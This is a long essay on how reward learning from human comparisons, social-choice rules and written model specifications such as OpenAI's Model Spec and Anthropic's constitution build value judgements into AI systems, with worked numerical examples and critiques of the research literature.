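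Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda also gives annotators a reason to lie. If the 60% claimed to prefer C to B, B's total would fall to 0.8, C's would rise to 1.0, and A would win with 1.2.

They illustrate the harm to minorities with an imaginary chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for students from low-income families. If 80% of users lose 1 point of utility from reading about it and 20% gain 100, mentioning it adds 19.2 points on average. But 80% of the comparisons favor answers that omit it, so the reward model learns to score those answers higher.

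Fitted rewards rank outputs by average utility if the hidden differences between people affect every output in the same random way. But Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover this ranking from comparisons alone. The Borda count uses only an output's position in each person's ranking, so an enormous benefit may carry no more weight than a small one. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that this could also be an advantage, because a rule that responded fully to extreme preferences might give a few fanatics too much power.

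### Reversing a unanimous preference

A real reward model can't score every output separately, since it has to judge responses that nobody has compared. It scores features of a response instead, and this can produce stranger results. Suppose the only features are warmth and accuracy. For 60% of annotators, each point of either is worth 1. The other 40% also value accuracy at 1 a point, but they dislike warmth and subtract 2 for each point of it. Everyone always picks the response they score higher:

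| Response | Warmth | Accuracy | Score from the 60% | Score from the 40% | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3 | 2 | 5 | −4 | 0.54 |
| Q | 2 | 2 | 4 | −2 | 0.27 |
| R | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The annotators split 60 to 40 on every pair, so the best fit spaces the three rewards equally. Going from Q to P adds one point of warmth and raises the reward by 0.27. Going from R to Q adds two points of warmth and two of accuracy, but also raises the reward by only 0.27. The two points of warmth alone would raise it by 0.54, so each point of accuracy must lower it by about 0.14. The reward model will therefore give the less accurate of two equally warm responses a higher reward, although every annotator would prefer the more accurate one.

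Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, prove that such reversals can happen even when the annotators have compared the pair in question and have compared every pair equally often. Their result covers reward models that add up weighted features, and it applies to the Bradley–Terry method and a wide class of similar ones. They test these methods against two axioms from social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting:

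- Pareto optimality: if everyone prefers one response to another, it gets the higher reward.
- Pairwise majority consistency: if the reward model can produce a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, it does so.

With weighted features, the standard methods can violate both conditions. If the reward model can score each response freely, the Bradley–Terry method satisfies the first condition but still violates the second. The 60/40 example shows this, because the majority ranks A above B and B above C.

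Ge and colleagues design a rule that satisfies both axioms. It considers only rankings that respect unanimous preferences and chooses among them based on the majority contests each response wins. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) explain in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* that reweighting the comparisons can also enforce both axioms.

These results don't show how often real reward models reverse a unanimous preference. Annotators rarely all agree, and developers usually train the features along with the weights, although Halpern and colleagues report that the failure extends to some richer models. The first axiom is also harder to reject than the second, because a reward that goes against everyone is hard to defend, while one that goes against the majority may be justified, as in the case of the Pell Grant. A designer who enforces the second axiom has therefore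 decided that how many people hold a preference matters more than how strongly they hold it.

The same problem remains when written principles replace annotators. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) treats each principle in a model's "constitution" as a voter that favours whichever of two responses follows it better. Splitting one principle into three can then give it three votes, just as splitting a rubric criterion into three can triple its influence.

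### How much average utility the method can lose

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure how far a trained model can fall short of the highest possible average utility. They assume that each user has utilities between 0 and 1 and chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula, with the gap between utilities multiplied by β. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves.

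Some loss is unavoidable. Let β be 10, and suppose one user in 21 cares a great deal about getting A, while the others slightly prefer B:

| | Utility of A | Utility of B |
|---|---|---|
| One user | 1 | 0 |
| Each of the other twenty | 0 | 0.01 |
| Average | 0.048 | 0.0095 |

The first user almost always picks A, and the others pick B only 52.5% of the time. Overall, A and B each win half of the comparisons, yet A's average utility is five times B's. If there are many responses like B and each user makes only one comparison, no method can find A except by luck. Every method therefore has a distortion of at least about β/2 when β is large.

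Gölz and colleagues show that a method called Nash learning from human feedback achieves this limit, while RLHF does worse. When developers don't restrict how far the model can move from its original behaviour, RLHF's distortion is at least about β for large β, and at most about β²/4. When they do restrict this, the distortion can grow exponentially with β, or even have no upper bound if they choose the comparison pairs in certain ways.

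The exponential loss arises when most comparisons involve responses that the model rarely gives. Suppose most comparisons are between C and either A or B, but the limit on how far training can move the model lets it give C only occasionally. The rewards for A and B will then mostly reflect how each does against C, even though the model mostly chooses between A and B. Gölz and colleagues note that Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models, fits the same formula to users' votes, so its top model may be less useful on average than one ranked below it.

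These are worst cases, and other researchers have questioned how much they matter. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues call RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner" in the subtitle of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*. They analyse a version of RLHF that clips the rewards, and focus on the mismatch between the responses being compared and those the model gave before RLHF.

Either way, measuring distortion requires comparing utilities between people. In Gölz and colleagues' model, β is the same for everyone, so consistent choices again count as strong preferences. If Ann is decisive by temperament and Bo is hesitant, Ann's preferences will count for more in the average, even if Bo has more at stake. Someone who thinks this is unfair has no reason to want low distortion measured this way.

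Developers could collect more than a single choice from each annotator. Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild conditions, two comparisons from each annotator are enough to identify the kinds of annotators and how common each kind is. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) shows that the time people take to answer can help a designer find the option with the highest average utility. But the designer then has to decide how to interpret quick answers from fast readers.

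### Disagreements that no single reward can fit

A group's preferences can also form a cycle, even when each member's are consistent. Suppose a third of annotators rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. This is called a Condorcet cycle.

In the Bradley–Terry formula, a two-thirds majority corresponds to a reward gap of ln 2, or about 0.69. The reward would therefore have to fall by 0.69 from A to B, from B to C, and from C back to A. No three numbers can do this, and the best fit gives all three responses the same reward.

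Dong and colleagues use an example of this kind to study how a reward model's features affect its error, which they divide into two parts. The embedding loss comes from features too coarse to distinguish responses that people rank differently. The agreement cost comes from preferences that no single reward could fit, even with perfect features. If the features can't distinguish A from C, the model has to predict an even split between them, although two thirds of annotators prefer C. If the features distinguish all three responses, the embedding loss disappears, but the model now has to fit the cycle, which no single reward can do.

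They prove that, under mild conditions, richer features reduce a lower limit on the first kind of error and raise a lower limit on the second. In tests on simulated data and on people's joke ratings and sushi rankings, total error was often lowest with features of intermediate richness.

The increase in total error that Dong and colleagues observed with finer features probably depends on how they fitted or restricted the rewards. Adding detail to the features can't make the best available fit worse, since a reward model could give the extra detail no weight. In the three-response example, the total error is the same with coarse and fine features, and only its source changes. Dong and colleagues' division of the error is still useful, because it shows that a better reward model won't necessarily resolve a disagreement. Disagreement may seem smaller with coarse features only because those features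 don't distinguish between the responses people disagree about.

### Other ways to combine preferences

The 60/40 example can be used to compare the alternatives, but some of them need utilities on a common scale. Suppose the larger group's utilities are 1 for A, 0.5 for B and 0 for C, while the smaller group's are 1 for B, 0.5 for C and 0 for A:

| Method | What users get | Value judgement |
|---|---|---|
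| Standard reward model | B | Broad acceptability matters more than a majority's first choice |
| Nash learning | A | The larger side should win, however strongly the other side objects |
| Maximin over the two groups | A a third of the time and B otherwise | The worse-off group comes first |
| Separate models | A for the 60%, B for the 40% | People should get what they themselves prefer |
| Following a randomly chosen person | A 60% of the time, B 40% | Everyone should have an equal chance to decide |

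Instead of fitting a reward, Nash learning looks for a policy whose responses win at least half of the comparisons against those of any other policy. In the Condorcet cycle, this policy gives each of the three responses a third of the time, which seems a fair way to treat an unresolved disagreement. But when one response beats all the others, as A does here, the policy gives that response every time, so 40% of users always get their last choice. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) notes that Nash learning's guarantee for the whole population doesn't extend to groups within it, and studies how to give each group its own guarantee.

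Maximin training chooses the policy under which the worst-off group does best. In the example, mixing A and B gives both groups an expected utility of 0.67. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) compares the choice between maximin and maximising the average to the older dispute between Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls, who gave priority to the worst off.

The result also depends on how the designer divides people into groups. If she divides the same users into two age groups with the same mix of opinions, both groups get an average of 0.6 from A and 0.7 from B, so maximin would now choose B every time. Maximin doesn't protect a minority whose members are spread evenly across the designer's groups.

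A less extreme option, Nash welfare, multiplies people's utilities together. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half of the people and 1 to the rest. Both average 2, but for two people the products are 4 and 3, so Nash welfare favours the response that everyone values equally. As with the product of helpfulness and safety scores, the designer has to decide where zero lies on each scale.

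Siththaranjan and colleagues keep one reward model but have it estimate a distribution of scores for each response. They tested this on a dataset in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. A standard model trained on both kinds of judgement scored the harmful response above the safe one for 25.1% of prompts designed to trick chatbots. When they used a score near the bottom of each response's estimated distribution, the figure fell to 13.4% for one version of the method, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. This gives priority to a response's harshest judges. That seems right for instructions on making weapons, but it would heavily penalise a political satire that most people enjoy and a few detest.

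If an assistant follows the preferences of a randomly chosen person for each answer, nobody gains by lying about what they want. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses this method as its main example of one with this property. But if one person in a thousand wants the assistant to insult people, it will do so in about one of every thousand answers.

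Training separate models for different people or groups avoids many of these conflicts, because one person can have short answers and another long ones. The work of training them grows quickly if the groups overlap, since ten groups can produce up to 1,024 combinations of memberships. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* describes one approach that reduces this work by learning features that everyone shares, along with a reward function for each person or group.

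The harder problem is that an assistant's answers also affect people who don't use it. A landlord may prefer an assistant that writes threatening letters to tenants. A model trained on the landlord's comparisons will learn to write them, without any input from the tenants. The other methods in the table would also leave out the tenants' preferences unless the designer included tenants among the annotators.

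## Whether these judgements are hidden, and ways to expose them

A tenant who gets a threatening letter from a landlord's AI assistant is unlikely to know that the developers collected comparisons only from landlords. The developers know whom they asked, but they may never have thought of that choice as deciding whose interests count. A judgement can therefore be built into a system without being hidden, and it can be hidden from some people but obvious to others.

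GPT-5's training multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score, but this judgement isn't hidden, because anyone can read about OpenAI's rule. Other judgements are hidden even from the designers. Developers had been fitting reward models to comparisons for years before researchers showed that the method can amount to a Borda count. The engineers whose driving rewards tolerated thousands of times too many crashes had presumably never calculated how many crashes those rewards would tolerate.

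Some choices are hard to notice because a whole field makes them. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) argues that types of model, such as deep learning, organise what researchers work on, and that deep learning's rise was value-laden and not simply objective. Researchers can't choose such values intentionally until they recognise them. Publishing more about a system helps users and affected people see what its designers already know, but designers can't disclose judgements they made without noticing.

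### Inductive risk

The argument from inductive risk, which philosophers of science associate with Richard Rudner (1953) and Heather Douglas (2000), is their standard answer to an engineer who might say that choosing a threshold or a discount factor is a technical matter and involves no values. Evidence never makes a hypothesis completely certain, so a scientist has to decide how much is enough to accept it. That depends on how bad it would be to be wrong, which is a value judgement.

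According to *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), Douglas said the common wisdom of her time was that only "epistemic values", those concerned with knowledge, have a legitimate role in science. That view appears to have lost ground since.

The argument applies directly to AI systems that act on uncertain predictions. Suppose a chatbot's filter estimates the probability p that a request comes from someone planning an attack. Refusing an innocent person has a cost C, and helping an attacker has a cost L. Refusing has the lower expected cost when pL > (1 − p)C, which means when

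p > C/(C + L).

A threshold of 0.5 is right only if helping an attacker is exactly as bad as refusing an innocent person, and a threshold of 0.01 is right if it is 99 times as bad. An engineer who leaves the threshold at the software's default of 0.5 has treated the two mistakes as equally bad, whether or not she thinks they are.

She could instead report the probability and leave the decision to someone else. Weather forecasters do this, but a filter has to answer or refuse each request, so someone has to choose its threshold.

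Researchers can face the same problem when they only report results. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) discusses a prediction challenge in which models predicted people's life outcomes poorly. If researchers wrongly conclude that life outcomes are hard to predict, governments may miss a chance to make their policies more effective. The opposite mistake may lead governments to waste money on algorithms that fail the people they were meant to help.

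*Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) extends the argument to definitions, including that of artificial general intelligence. A definition that favours certain goals or tasks can have large social effects, so social and political values should influence which one we adopt. This is useful here because describing an outcome is much like defining it. But the risk with a definition is that it will serve people badly, since it can't be false in the way a hypothesis can.

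The argument applies only to choices whose bad consequences someone could foresee. It shows that the engineer can't defend the threshold on technical grounds alone, not that her values are bad or that she has concealed them.

### What 94 alignment papers left unsaid

Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, examined how openly researchers discuss the values they are trying to build in. They read 94 papers on value alignment and answered a set of questions about each. Two people annotated every paper, and the table shows how often annotators agreed:

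| Finding | Share of papers | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither defines nor describes values | 79% | 75.1% | 0.22 |
| Uses preferences as a stand-in for values | 82% | 85.5% | 0.47 |
| Uses utility maximisation, explicitly or implicitly | 87% | 84.2% | 0.37 |
| Describes values "thinly", without their social context | 66% | 52.8% | 0.24 |

Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. If two people each answered "yes" at random for 87% of papers, they would still agree about 77% of the time, so 84.2% agreement is only about 7 points above chance. Kappa can also understate agreement when most answers are the same, and a version that adjusts for this gives 0.69 for the utility question. The least secure of the three main findings is that 79% of papers don't define values. The finding about thin descriptions is even less secure, since the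 annotators agreed on only about half the papers.

The sample is also narrow. Smart and colleagues began with four influential papers, three on training language assistants and one on learning rewards from human comparisons. They collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited at least one of them, and kept the 94 that treated value alignment as a central concern. All four starting papers use human preferences for training, so papers that cite them are likely to do so too. Smart and colleagues find the 87% figure unsurprising, because utility maximisation is an inherent part of reinforcement learning from human feedback.

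McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) instead started from a keyword search for their review, *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*. They analysed 172 papers published up to November 2023 and found that definitions of value alignment were diverse, often shallow and sometimes missing. This supports the complaint about vagueness, but not the exact percentages. Only one person coded the papers, so there is no measure of agreement between coders.

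Researchers who don't define values in a paper aren't necessarily hiding anything. Someone who makes training 10% faster, for example, may have little reason to define them. Some researchers are also quite open about whose preferences their methods reflect. Smart and colleagues quote one of their four starting papers, in which Ouyang and colleagues state that their method aligns the model with the preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers, and not with human values in any broader sense.

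Papers that claim neutrality are more worrying. Smart and colleagues quote a 2018 paper by Jan Leike and others, which describes its approach as "agnostic to the ethical paradigm" if developers can supply enough feedback. This claim resembles Gabriel's simple thesis that people can load whatever values they like once the technical problem is solved. It also leaves out how developers will combine feedback from people who disagree.

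A developer can use a reward as a convenient tool without believing that values are individual, unchanging and reducible to one quantity, so Smart and colleagues go too far when they argue that anyone who uses preference optimisation is committed to that belief. The trained model will still behave as though these assumptions were true, however, and the developer may not have told its users where they misrepresent people's values.

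### The case for writing trade-offs as numbers

Defenders of utilities and rewards can argue that value judgements are more hidden without them. Every decision with limited time or money involves trade-offs, whether or not anyone writes them down, and unwritten ones are harder to find and easier to deny.

Suppose a government spends $20 million on a crossing that will save ten lives, and rejects a $20 million barrier on another road that would have saved twenty. This can happen without anyone being callous, if two committees each think hard about their own road but refuse to put a price on life. If they had written down how much they would spend to save a life, someone could have compared the figures and saved ten more people with the same money.

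A number also gives people something definite to dispute. Researchers could work out how many crashes a published driving reward would allow because its designers had written the penalties as numbers. They could not have worked this out from an instruction to "drive carefully". Tzeng and Dignum (2025), in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, likewise argue that a transparent way of combining people's values lets them see how much weight their own values get.

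This is a strong argument for stating trade-offs that a designer has to make anyway, but it is much weaker when applied to a learned reward model. The model scores each answer using exchange rates that are spread across a huge set of learned parameters, so nobody can read them as a list. People outside the company may also be unable to interpret the mathematics. Smart and colleagues quote the anthropologist David Graeber, who complained that economics combines a very simple model of human nature with formulas that non-specialists can rarely understand, let alone criticise.

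A written number also applies to decisions beyond the one that prompted it. If a careers program records that music is worth $20,000 a year to the woman who can't rank a career in law against one playing the clarinet, it will use that figure for every job it finds. She can inspect the figure and object to it, but publishing it doesn't reveal a value she already had.

### Documentation, sensitivity tests and separate objectives

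The simplest remedy is to publish the system's design. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) proposes that developers of reinforcement learning systems write "Reward Reports". It identifies four kinds of design choice that carry risks: how far ahead the system looks, what it is rewarded for, what information it leaves out, and how several agents train together.

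A Reward Report for the self-driving car would list its rewards for distance and crashes, but readers would still have to work out how much crash risk the car will take. The designers also can't report choices they don't know they have made, and pedestrians, who share that risk, are unlikely to read the report.

Designers can use a sensitivity test to find some of the judgements that documentation misses. They change one choice, such as a weight or a time horizon, and check whether any of the system's decisions change. This applies the earlier test for harmless choices to a whole system. McKinlay and colleagues ran a small test like this on their own review. They counted a paper towards a theme if at least 10% of its coded passages concerned that theme, then tried other cut-offs between 5% and 20% and found little difference.

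OpenAI's measure of how well its models follow the company's guidelines involves more choices that could be varied. Guo and Wolfe (2026) describe it in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*. It uses 596 test prompts to cover 225 clauses of the Model Spec, the public document describing how OpenAI wants its models to behave. A language model grades each response from 1 to 7, five times, and the response passes if the median grade is 6 or 7. GPT-4o passed 72% of the tests and GPT-5 Thinking passed 89%. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because they aren't weighted by importance or by how often each situation arises.

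We can see why the weights might matter by inventing two models. Model X passes 95% of style tests and 80% of safety tests, while model Y passes 85% and 88%, and there are equally many tests of each kind:

| Weight of a safety test compared with a style test | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 87.5% | 86.5% |
| 1.25 times | 86.7% | 86.7% |
| Twice | 85.0% | 87.0% |

The test shows that X ranks higher only if a safety failure is less than 1.25 times as bad as a style failure. The developer can then ask people who have never heard of the scoring formula whether they think that is true. Changing the pass mark from 6 to 5 might also reverse the order, if one model narrowly fails many tests and the other fails a few badly.

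A sensitivity test can't show which weight is right, and somebody has to decide what to vary. Ten choices with three settings each give 59,049 combinations, far too many to train a separate model for each. All the variants may also share an assumption that the designer hasn't noticed. In every row of the table, for example, good style can make up for poor safety.

A third remedy avoids choosing a weight until people can see what it would do. The designer keeps the objectives separate and presents several policies. Suppose a delivery company can program its vans in four ways:

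| Policy | Deliveries per day | Injuries per year |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 100 | 4 |
| Moderate | 90 | 2 |
| Erratic | 85 | 3 |
| Slow | 70 | 1 |

The company can reject the erratic policy without any weights, since the moderate one makes more deliveries and causes fewer injuries. The choice among the other three is a value judgement. If the manager chooses the moderate policy over the fast one, she gives up ten daily deliveries to avoid two injuries a year, so preventing one injury a year must be worth at least five daily deliveries to her. Because she also rejects the slow policy, it must be worth at most twenty. With a single reward, an engineer would have fixed the rate between deliveries and injuries before the manager saw any of these options.

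Tzeng and Dignum cite methods that use several objectives to align systems with more than one moral value, but these methods still depend on how designers measure each objective. The "injuries" column counts a broken wrist and a broken spine as equal, which is already a judgement about how much each matters. With ten objectives instead of two, there could be thousands of policies that no other policy beats on every measure, and the manager would need help choosing. Neither the table nor the manager's choice reflects what pedestrians think.

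### Values written in prose

Developers now also state the values they want in ordinary language, which more people can read than a formula. OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that the company reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

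Few people would object to any of these, but the blogger thezvi observes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that they often conflict, so the document is necessarily about trade-offs. OpenAI accepts this in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), published before the revision, which describes being "helpful and safe" as a matter of "inherently value-laden decision-making" that intelligence alone can't settle. It also reports that OpenAI's staff could often reach real consensus once they had written the trade-offs down precisely enough to make their disagreements concrete.

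The Spec resolves some conflicts by ranking instructions. OpenAI's hard rules take priority over anything a developer or user asks for, while users can override many of the defaults. This is a kind of lexical priority, but unlike a lexical ranking of risks, it leaves many answers to be determined by lower-ranked instructions, because a rule against helping someone build a bomb permits nearly every ordinary answer.

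OpenAI settles other conflicts explicitly. In its March 2026 guidance, it told models to be polite but not to tell white lies. For many conflicts, though, it only listed considerations. For instance, an agent working on a task should avoid irreversible actions but balance this against finishing quickly. OpenAI didn't specify how much delay an agent should accept to avoid a small chance of deleting someone's files, so that tradeoff is left to the model and depends on its training.

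Changes to values are easier to notice when the values are written down. Both the October version and the previous one are public, so thezvi could compare them and found that OpenAI had removed sections headed "love humanity" and "be curious". OpenAI described the removed material as style guidance, but thezvi thinks that loving humanity is not a matter of style. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI's reason is that a model's way of responding should adapt to each user's language, culture and preferences.

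Infobae also describes an example from the new Spec. A model helping someone compare job offers may use priorities the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it shows these assumptions and lets the person correct them. This shows how the model weighs those priorities to the one person who knows whether the weighting is right. It works less well when the choice mostly affects someone else.

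Anthropic trained its Claude models on a constitution before releasing it to the public. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, recounts how a user named Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long document about its values in late 2025. Amanda Askell of Anthropic soon confirmed that the model had been trained on it, and Anthropic published the full constitution in January 2026. Until then, most users didn't know about the value judgements in it, although Anthropic's staff did. Even the published text doesn't reveal everything about how it affects a model.

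In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic describes the document as the final authority on its vision for Claude and writes that its content directly shapes Claude's behaviour. It adds that some specialised models don't fully fit the constitution, and that it will use places such as its system cards, the reports it publishes about its models, to disclose where Claude's behaviour differs from its intentions. Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that Anthropic uses the text to produce synthetic training data and to rank responses. The constitution also explains the reasons for its guidance, and in *Claude's new constitution* Anthropic writes that it thinks this makes training more likely to produce good values.

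Ranking responses can turn written guidelines back into numbers. Suppose a developer's guidelines say that honesty usually comes before kindness, and a language model uses them to rank pairs of letters in which the two conflict. If the honest letter wins 51% of the time, the Bradley–Terry formula gives it a reward only 0.04 higher than the kind one. If it wins 99% of the time, the gap is about 4.6. Both results are consistent with "usually", but a model trained on one would write very different letters from a model trained on the other. An outsider would need to see the rankings as well as the guidelines to find out how much more weight honesty gets than kindness.

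OpenAI calls its Spec "an interface, not an implementation", because it describes the behaviour the company wants and not every detail of how to produce it. This is reasonable, since training methods change faster than aims do. The company acknowledges that training can teach models something unintended, or teach them the right answers for the wrong reasons. After the October revision, it said that its models didn't yet fully reflect the new Spec and that it was exploring new ways to teach them its principles. Readers can learn what OpenAI intends from the Spec, but they have to test the models to find out which judgements the models make.

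### Thick models of value

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that neither numbers nor ordinary prose can represent values well. A preference ranking doesn't show whether a preference comes from someone's values or from an addiction, a passing fad or pressure from other people. Prose can express reasons, but nothing in the text determines how its principles fit together. If a student asks a system that is meant to "be helpful" for the answers to a take-home exam, it could arguably help by giving them, by refusing so that the student learns, or by explaining the ideas without giving the answers.

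Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", which restrict what can count as a value and record how values relate to one another. They compare such a model to a grammar, which restricts how we form sentences but not what we say with them. One such model might accept only things that are part of living well, and exclude things, such as acquiring wealth, that are only a means to something else. Others might require that a value come from real moral experience, hold up from many points of view, or improve on an earlier value by correcting an omission.

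Their main example is Moral Graph Elicitation, a method by Klingefjord and colleagues. A language model interviews people about a difficult question, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion, and asks what they would pay attention to when choosing their words. They may answer that the response should be kind or supportive. If the model asked only for preferences, people would divide over whether to recommend the abortion, and if it asked for written principles, many would reply with slogans such as "pro-life" or "pro-choice".

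This would expose much more of someone's reasoning than a ranking does. For example, an assistant asked for health advice might learn that the user cares about vitality and joy, and not about living as long as possible.

However, the method needs value judgements to decide what to record. Edelman and colleagues criticise economists who "launder" preferences by counting only those that people would have with full information, because someone has to decide what counts as full information. Their own method also requires someone to decide what counts as living well. If a monk values obedience and an investor values wealth for its own sake, the designer may classify both values as something else.

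In the abortion example, a woman who believes that abortion kills a child may say the response should attend to the child's right to live. A designer who discards this as a slogan takes a side, but recording it as a value still leaves unclear how the system should weigh it against the girl's freedom to decide. People may agree that the response should be compassionate only because they haven't yet discussed what compassion requires.

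Tzeng and Dignum raise a similar difficulty about abstract values in general. Two people may both appeal to the good of the community, one to defend a polluting factory for its jobs and the other to oppose it for its pollution. A thick model could record their reasons and perhaps help them find a compromise, but it doesn't determine whether an AI system should approve the factory.

Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical, with few implementations. They also don't claim complete neutrality, since they want designers to take a stance on what values are while leaving people free to decide which values to hold. Designers could test how far that freedom extends by running the same interviews under two definitions of a value and comparing the resulting assistants. If the two assistants gave the girl different advice, the choice of definition would have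 affected what they recommend as well as the form in which values are recorded.
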